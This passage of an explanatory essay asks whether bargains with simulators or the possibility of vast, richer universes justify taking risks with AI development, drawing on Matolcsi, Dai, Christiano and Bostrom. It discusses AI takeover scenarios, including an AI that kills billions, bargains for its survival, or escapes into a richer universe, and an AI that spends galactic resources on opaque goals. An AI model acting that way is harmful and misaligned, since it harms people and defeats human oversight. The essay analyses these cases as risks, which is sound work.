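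This version also comes close to Pascal's mugging. If an AI's utility has no upper limit, the largest reward any simulator might offer could matter more to it than a likely reward of ten planets, and that simulator may not care about humans. The bargain is therefore easier to defend if the AI is confident that the outside universe is limited in size.

### What the bargain is worth

A trade is possible because people and AIs may value planets differently. Suppose humanity succeeds in half of all worlds, and in each of those it gives up ten of its 10^20 planets to save one in a failed world. A person whose utility levels off at one inhabited planet (a simple kind of bounded utility) would judge this trade differently from a person who values every planet equally.

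| | Levels off at one planet | Linear in planets |
|---|---|---|
| No bargain | 0.5 | 5 × 10^19 |
| Bargain | 1 | 5 × 10^19 − 4.5 |
| Success in every world | 1 | 10^20 |

The bargain gives the first person everything she wants. It is slightly worse than no bargain for the second, because she gives up ten planets to save one. She also still loses half of all possible value when AI takes over. Matolcsi says it is a bad deal for total utilitarians. He supports it because he also cares about his friends and their children in the ordinary way, and thinks enough other people do too.

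Soares thinks that our descendants may prefer to use the planets for something else. Matolcsi finds this hard to reconcile with warnings that AI will kill everyone's children. If people could greatly reduce that danger by promising a billionth of their future resources, anyone who refused would show that they care mainly about the size of the future.

The AI's utility also matters, because an AI that wants only to survive or to finish some limited task gains little from having a whole universe instead of a small part of one. Matolcsi suggests asking such an AI to hand over power to an aligned successor that will protect it. In the simulations, an AI that did so would always survive, one that only spared people would survive half the time, and one that harmed them would survive at most a quarter of the time.

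If the AI thought it had a 60% chance of being in a simulation and would otherwise be safe, its chances of survival would be 100%, 70% and at most 55%. But other simulators could make similar offers in exchange for something else, and the AI could plan to simulate and reward itself. Greenblatt expects this competition to use up most of the gain, and Matolcsi came to agree that this part of the plan would probably fail.

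### Whether it makes risky development more acceptable

The bargain makes almost no difference to someone whose utility is linear in resources. If a reckless project lowers the chance of success from 90% to 80%, she still loses, in expectation, a tenth of the possible value of the future.

The bargain does matter to someone who wants only one inhabited planet. Suppose it would save the Earth in half of the cases where AI takes over. The project then lowers her chance of getting what she wants from 95% to 90%, which is half the drop it would cause without the bargain. She would still need a good reason to accept that loss.

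Matolcsi warns against complacency. Keeping the Earth while losing the rest of the reachable universe might still be a huge tragedy, and the bargain gives little protection during the takeover. An AI racing against rivals could use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chances, since the planets it would lose for killing people are trivial compared with a universe. It might also want things that no decent simulator could give it, or not take simulations seriously. Matolcsi agrees with a comment by Christiano that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

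The bargain also depends on other worlds being careful. If developers everywhere reason alike and take more risks because they expect a rescue, fewer civilizations will be left to provide one. With only one success in every 200 worlds, survivors giving a millionth of their resources would make up for only half the loss from a delay, if that loss is at its upper limit of one part in 100 million. An AI facing that loss would have no reason to accept the bargain.

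## Whether larger universes justify taking risks with AI

The bargain with simulators offers little to someone who wants as much value as possible, because it saves only a few planets out of a whole universe. But larger universes might give them a more direct reason to take risks. If advanced AI could reach far more computing power than our universe contains, the potential value might seem large enough to justify almost any danger.

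### Universes richer than ours

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, suggested in 2014 that our universe might be too small to care about. People once thought it could support unlimited computation, but the best guess is now about 10^120 operations. Dai imagined Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, who cares only about herself, at a time when both thought there was a 50% chance that the universe could support only 10^120 operations and a 50% chance that it could support at least 3↑↑↑3.

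They could make a deal. If the universe turns out to be small, Tom gives Eve everything he owns, $1 million. If it turns out to be vast, Eve gives Tom $100,000. Eve gains $450,000 on average. Tom is happy too, because money that improves humanity's chances is worth far more to him in a universe with room for so many lives.

People who are unsure which moral theory is right could make similar deals with themselves. Bostrom and Ord proposed that such a person imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and do what the parliament decides. Dai noticed that the total utilitarian delegates would have traded away their votes in small universes for more votes in vast ones. Since we seem to live in a small one, perhaps we should act as if they had given up their votes here. Dai found that he still cared about how many lives our universe could hold, and left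 the question open.

In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai (2018) looked for value outside our universe instead. If every mathematical structure exists, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed, then universes with far more computing power than ours probably contain many simulations of it. If we are in one of these simulations, we might escape by exploiting a bug in the computer or a weakness in the simulators' psychology. The simulators might also release us out of kindness, or because they want someone to talk to. We could even influence a universe with more computing power that doesn't simulate us, if beings there work out what we would decide and act on the answer.

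Dai would leave all this to a superintelligence descended from us. It would first decide whether the idea was wise, then use part of our universe's resources to search for richer universes and work out how our actions affect them. The plan raises philosophical questions that no experiment can settle, such as how to value the unfamiliar things other universes may contain, and a single mistake could waste more value than our universe can hold.

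He concludes that we should protect and improve our civilization's ability to do philosophy. He wants AIs that are good at philosophy as well as aligned, so that they can correct their users' philosophical mistakes instead of deferring to them. He doesn't argue for building AI sooner. He isn't sure whether the idea is a form of Pascal's mugging, but he points out that he only wants us to reach a position where we can find out the right choice, and isn't asking anyone to pay the mugger.

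### The argument for risk

Nobody seems to have published a complete argument from richer universes to taking risks with AI. Its parts are all in the literature, though, and they fit together like this:

1. Value grows without limit as the amount of computation grows.
2. There is some chance that vast or infinite computation is available, in our universe or a richer one.
3. Only advanced AI could reach it.
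4. So any risk from AI is worth taking, as long as disaster isn't certain.

Suppose AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone and, if it doesn't, a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a universe with room for 10^100 good lives. Building it then has an expected value of 10^93 lives, compared with perhaps 10 billion if we never build it. Someone who accepts fanaticism has to prefer building the AI.

### Does value keep growing?

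Bostrom (2024) observes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. If their values reflect this preference, a richer universe is worth little more to them than this one.

In comments on his impossibility results, Christiano says he thinks that, within a given universe, twice as many flourishing lives are nearly twice as good. But he doesn't think that what happens in a universe matters much more because the universe is larger. If one universe could hold 10^20 lives and an equally simple one 10^30, he might care twice as much about the larger one, or only 1.000001 times as much, but certainly not 10^10 times. Each life in the larger universe therefore counts for less, which a commenter debating him found counterintuitive.

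Doubting that value is unlimited might not be enough to avoid the conclusion. Beckstead and Thomas showed that an agent who adds up the utility functions of different moral theories becomes a fanatic if even one of them is unbounded. In Dai's parliament, by contrast, a theory's influence depends on how plausible it is, not on the size of the utilities it assigns.

One commenter on Dai's 2018 post illustrated why this matters with a theory that multiplies total welfare by the exponential of the population. Hardly anyone would believe this theory, but it would eventually outweigh all the others if we added the theories' utilities without rescaling them. He therefore first puts theories on a common scale, using the highest expected utility that each could achieve if we followed it alone. An unbounded theory may have no such maximum, so this method doesn't yet give us a way to scale the theory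 that causes the problem.

Even in a parliament, total utilitarians might want to bet heavily on larger universes. Dai thought that over 80% of the delegates who care about the size of the future would value a universe with 10^(10^120) operations at least 100 times as much as one with 10^120. Another commenter estimated 50% or 60%. The rest of the parliament would still object to a 90% chance of killing everyone.

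### Would only AI reach it?

The argument for taking risks with AI needs some chance that we could reach vast computation or influence what happens there, not just a chance that it exists. Its existence is hard to rule out, because that would take certainty about physics, but most ways for the universe to be vast would leave the computation beyond our reach and influence. For example, if space goes on forever beyond our cosmic horizon, AI won't help us get there.

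We might be able to reach a richer universe that simulates ours, though perhaps not easily. One commenter pointed out that if most simulations of us run in worlds like our own, we might have to pass through many of those worlds before reaching a much richer one. Dai replied that some richer universes probably also simulate us directly, so our decisions could influence those without passing through the others first.

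If only a superintelligence could find such a universe, that is a reason to build one eventually, but not to build one this decade or accept a high risk of losing control of it. Dai's plan depends on an AI that shares our values and reasons well about philosophy. An unaligned AI that escaped into a richer universe would use it for its own purposes, and a larger universe has room for more suffering.

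### A safer path to the same prize

The argument's main mistake is that its last step compares building AI dangerously only with never building it, and leaves out the option of building it more carefully.

Suppose rushing has a 20% chance of disaster and a careful approach has a 5% chance. If we survive, either approach has a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching the prize. The careful approach also takes longer, so 1,000 people die whom an earlier AI would have saved.

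| Lives at stake in the prize | Expected lives if we rush | Expected lives if we are careful, minus the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 800 | −50 |
| 10 million | 8,000 | 8,500 |
| 1 trillion | 800 million | about 950 million |
| 10^100 | 8 × 10^96 | about 9.5 × 10^96 |

Rushing AI development is better only if success would be worth less than about 6.7 million lives. Above that threshold, the advantage of the careful approach grows in proportion to the value of success. A vast universe therefore strengthens the case for safety, because the losses from waiting become trivial compared with what success could gain.

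Infinite value doesn't justify taking more risk either. In ordinary arithmetic, both approaches have infinite expected value, so neither is better. With Chen and Rubio's surreal numbers, rushing is worth 0.0008ω and being careful is worth 0.00095ω minus a finite loss from delay, so being careful is infinitely better.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) made the general point without appealing to richer universes. Each year that we delay settling the accessible universe, an enormous number of potential lives are lost. But the paper concludes that utilitarians should maximize the chance that settlement eventually happens, rather than the speed of technological progress.

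### When waiting lowers the chance

Being careful is a mistake if the delay makes us much less likely to reach advanced AI at all. In the example above, suppose there is a 30% chance that a delay leads to a permanent ban on AI or a nuclear war that ends civilization. The careful approach then has a 0.7 × 0.95 = 66.5% chance of reaching advanced AI safely, compared with 80% if we rush. In that case we should rush, and a fanatic should do so even if a great many people die now as a result.

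If the value of a safe AI launch outweighs everything else, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance that a launch would be safe by a larger proportion than it lowers the chance that we ever get to launch. This rule doesn't depend on how large that value is. Learning that the universe is 10^100 times larger than we thought therefore shouldn't affect our decision about when to build AI, unless it also changes one of these probabilities.

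Suppose launching AI now carries a 20% risk of disaster, and that risk falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%. If civilization has a 0.1% chance per year of losing its future for some other reason, waiting is clearly better, and we should keep waiting for about 28 years, until the launch risk falls to around 1%. If the other dangers add up to 0.3% per year, we should stop waiting when the launch risk reaches around 3%. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* likewise finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept even more.

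The selfish case is different because each person alive today will probably die while waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only existing people, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching now gives them longer lives than never launching if

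(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x has to be below about 97%.

Again, this supports extreme risks only if the alternative is never launching. When Bostrom allows for a delay, the best choice is often to wait, usually for less than ten years. Making life after superintelligence 1,000 or 10,000 times better changes this surprisingly little, because life before superintelligence then hardly counts and the choice depends mainly on the chance of surviving to enjoy the better life.

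A person with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year. In the example where the risk starts at 20%, waiting a year raises the chance of a safe launch by the same 2.5%, so existing people should launch almost immediately. A total utilitarian should wait 28 years, because she values the prize just as much if later generations receive it.

The best case for accepting a high risk comes from the ordinary interests of people alive today and doesn't need a vast universe. Bostrom deliberately leaves out simulations and infinite ethics, noting that life expectancy might otherwise be infinite with or without superintelligence. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* explains that he had also planned to consider the question with the aim of minimizing existential risk, but left that for future work.

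Vast universes could also support taking risks with AI indirectly, though neither Dai nor Bostrom suggests this. If the total utilitarian delegates in Dai's parliament had traded away their votes in small universes, delegates who care mainly about existing people would have more say here, and they might vote to launch AI sooner. This argument requires us to honour a deal that nobody made, and Dai wasn't convinced that we should.

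### Starting the expansion earlier

Delay could also shrink the prize, since distant galaxies are moving out of reach. *Cosmic's Mugger*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates how much risk it would be worth taking to begin expanding into space one second sooner. It assumes that our descendants fill a sphere that grows at the speed of light. After t seconds the sphere's volume is proportional to t³, so an extra second is worth a probability of doom p if

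(1 − p) × (t + 1)³ > t³.

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − (t/(t + 1))³, or about 3/t when t is large. If the expansion lasts 10^17 seconds (around 3 billion years), we should accept a risk of at most 3 in 10^17 to start a second earlier. The limit for starting a year earlier is about one in a billion. As the expected future gets larger, the acceptable risk tends towards zero.

The result is very different if value grows exponentially. If each extra second doubled the value of the future, starting one second earlier would justify any risk of doom below 50%. Starting a minute earlier would justify near-certain doom, with only about one chance in 10^18 of survival.

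The post finds no way for value to grow this fast that seems likely. Its author considers quantum computers, but doubts that physics would allow such growth. Value could also grow this fast if the true morality required making the number on some counter as large as possible, since a few more atoms could store another binary digit and double the number. This is absurd, but its probability presumably isn't zero, and an agent with unbounded utility would have to base its decision about when we expand entirely on this possibility.

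The author responds that time travel, an equally strange possibility, would let our descendants start expanding at the beginning of the universe, so we should avoid every risk that might stop us from inventing it. This supports caution as strongly as the counterargument supports haste, and it isn't obvious which possibility is less likely.

### Many civilizations taking the same gamble

One possible argument for taking risks with AI is that a large universe probably contains other civilizations that might succeed if we fail. Suppose there are ten, and each takes a 20% risk of failure with AI. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.2^10, or about one in 10 million.

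| What the ten civilizations do | Chance that at least one survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes a 20% risk, all independent | 99.99999% | 8 |
| Each takes a 5% risk, all independent | almost exactly 100% | 9.5 |
| All share one 20% risk | 80% | 8 |
| All share one 5% risk | 95% | 9.5 |

With ten civilizations, it is almost certain that at least one survives, but two are still lost on average. The loss doesn't matter to a person whose utility levels off once there is one survivor. But she also gains nothing from a much larger universe, unless she cares about its size for some other reason. For someone who values every civilization equally, the higher risk is just as bad as it would be if we were alone.

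The number of surviving civilizations might matter less if they were all trying to reach the same prize, such as one enormous universe that any of them could improve. With ten civilizations and a one-in-1,000 chance for each survivor, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 0.8% if they rush and 0.95% if they are careful, so caution is still better. With a million civilizations, at least one almost certainly reaches it either way, so the prize would give us no reason to be careful or to hurry.

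*ECL Potential Objections and FAQ* explains why correlated choice also matters to people who dislike risk. If a million civilizations make the same choice we do, and their results are independent, the proportion that succeed will almost certainly be close to their average chance of success. Even someone who strongly dislikes uncertainty can then choose between options by comparing their average results.

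In our example, around 800,000 civilizations would survive if they all took the 20% risk and around 950,000 if they all took the 5% risk, and either number is very unlikely to be off by more than a few thousand. The more civilizations there are, the more certain it is that caution leads to more survivors.

But the results probably aren't independent, as Soares said of Greenblatt's insurance pool. *ECL Potential Objections and FAQ* notes that similar agents tend to make the same mistakes. If a popular training method has a hidden flaw and every civilization discovers that method first, they could all fail together. In the extreme case, shown in the third row of the table, ten civilizations give no more protection than one.

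Even if some civilization is bound to succeed somewhere, as Knutzen's argument implies for an infinite universe, its success would not save the people who die here.

### Rival vast universes

The argument so far has treated the payoff as a single outcome that we either reach or miss. Christiano objects that the universe could be vast in many ways, and that a fanatic can make any of them determine what we should do.

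His examples are less exotic than Dai's. He gives at least a 5% chance that civilizations could last extraordinarily long by computing with almost no wasted energy. He supposes there might be a 1% chance that such a civilization gets exponential returns from resources it gathers early, a 20% chance that space is vast and full of civilizations like ours, and a 5% chance that every possible set of physical constants exists somewhere. Each could make the number of lives 10^100 times larger than we would otherwise think.

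If early resources bring exponential returns, we should expand as quickly as possible, but if space is merely vast, avoiding extinction matters more than speed. Suppose an agent first considers a version of each hypothesis with 10^100 times the usual population, and thinks vast space is 20 times as likely. Vast space then counts for 20 times as much, so she should play it safe. But a version of exponential returns with 10^1,000 times the usual population is surely not 10^900 times less likely than the first version, so once she considers it, she should hurry. A still larger version of vast space would then favor safety again. She could also combine the two hypotheses, which multiplies the populations and lowers the probability only slightly by comparison.

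Christiano compares this to shuffling the outcomes of the St Petersburg game until any option seems to beat any other. He says that every time he has seen someone rely on unbounded utility in a substantive argument, it has led to paradoxes so severe that the argument could as easily have reached the opposite conclusion. He thinks we should stop reasoning this way and weight each kind of universe by how likely it is, instead of letting the largest ones dominate.

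The other commenter wasn't persuaded that our situation is this bad. He argued that lives we can't reach or influence shouldn't affect our choices, which excludes the vast space beyond our horizon. He also doubted that computing without waste could go on long enough to produce enormous numbers, because errors would build up. These replies work better against Christiano's examples than against richer universes that simulate ours, because our horizon and physics wouldn't limit those universes.

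If Christiano is right, the argument for risk fails, but a fanatic can't rely on the argument for caution either. The careful approach was better because it kept the same chance of the same prize. But an agent with unbounded utility can always find a larger prize that it could win only by rushing, just as *Cosmic's Mugger* identifies one that it could win only by being careful. The calculation is much more reliable for someone whose utility is bounded, even if the bound is extremely high, because there is a limit to how large the prizes can get.

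### Keeping options open

In the same discussion, Christiano suggests that even if enormous value is possible, a reasonable strategy is to preserve our options, find out what is going on and stay sane. If utility is large but bounded, this strategy probably also maximizes it, because a civilization that survives and keeps learning has the best chance of reaching the most valuable outcome.

A commenter on Dai's post applied similar reasoning to people who are uncertain which moral theory is right. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a theory on which infinite universes matter overwhelmingly and a 50% chance to one on which all universes matter. Under both theories, the best course for now is probably to look after our own universe, because we could later use its resources to search for larger ones or to trade with whoever lives there. The theories differ only in what we should do afterwards.

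Dai worries that people won't use these options well. If the first advanced AIs are brilliant at most things but defer to humans on philosophy, people might never reflect enough to notice what they are missing, or might use the AIs to convince themselves to adopt terrible values. The commenter is less concerned, because people who control AI could choose to deliberate for as long as they like and build a more philosophical AI later.

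Trusting such an AI could be difficult too. Another commenter expected most people to accept an AI that wanted the energy of one unused star for philosophical calculations, but to be less happy if it announced, for reasons no human could understand, that it was using 99.99% of the energy in every reachable galaxy on what looked like senseless waste. The possibility of Dai's richer universes could lead an AI to do this, and people would have no way to tell a profound discovery from a Pascal's mugging.

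### The cosmic host

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* comes closest to arguing that larger universes give us a reason to build superintelligence. The cosmic host is whatever powerful beings have the most influence over everything that exists, which could be simulators, alien civilizations, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, partly because it could exist in so many ways. The host may have norms, much as countries do, and we may have moral and selfish reasons to respect them.

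If the host can't reach our part of the universe, it currently has little influence here, because people don't know what it wants and couldn't do much to bring it about anyway. A superintelligence could work out the host's norms and act on them, so the host may want us to build one. Almost any host should welcome an AI aligned with it, since such an AI would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist.

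The host probably doesn't mind a delay in itself, since even a century makes almost no difference on an astronomical scale. But it may mind a delay that makes us less likely ever to build superintelligence. Bostrom compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops to check its safety measures, and competitors will catch up if it waits too long. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban advanced AI for six months. The ban is more likely to become permanent, because attitudes may harden and the agencies that enforce it may grow more powerful.

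This is the earlier exception, in which waiting lowers the chance of success. Suppose either pause would raise the chance that the superintelligence is one the host likes from 80% to 82%. If the developer's pause has a 0.1% chance of becoming permanent, the overall chance is 0.999 × 82%, or about 81.9%, so the host should favour it. If the global ban has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, the overall chance falls to 73.8%. If the ban had only a 1% chance of becoming permanent, the overall chance would be 81.2%, and the host should favour the ban too.

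Bostrom is unsure whether building superintelligence sooner would make it more or less agreeable to the host. He thinks the host may well want us to solve alignment first, as long as this doesn't make it much more likely that we never build superintelligence. Human values seem easy to satisfy with limited resources, so an AI that shares them could be a better neighbour than one that wants everything.

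The exception is a host made up mostly of AIs whose creators lost control of them. If alignment failures everywhere tend to produce AIs with the same goal, such a host might welcome another failure here. Its approval would be a strange reason for people to risk their lives, unless they expected it to reward or punish them. And if failures produce AIs with many competing goals, even this host might prefer that we succeed at alignment.

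All of this depends on guesses about beings nobody has met, as Bostrom acknowledges in his many qualifications. He also suggests that the host may care how we decide as well as what we decide, and that single-minded maximizing may be wrong. If so, those who already live in a richer universe might think badly of a civilization that gambled everyone's lives on getting into it.
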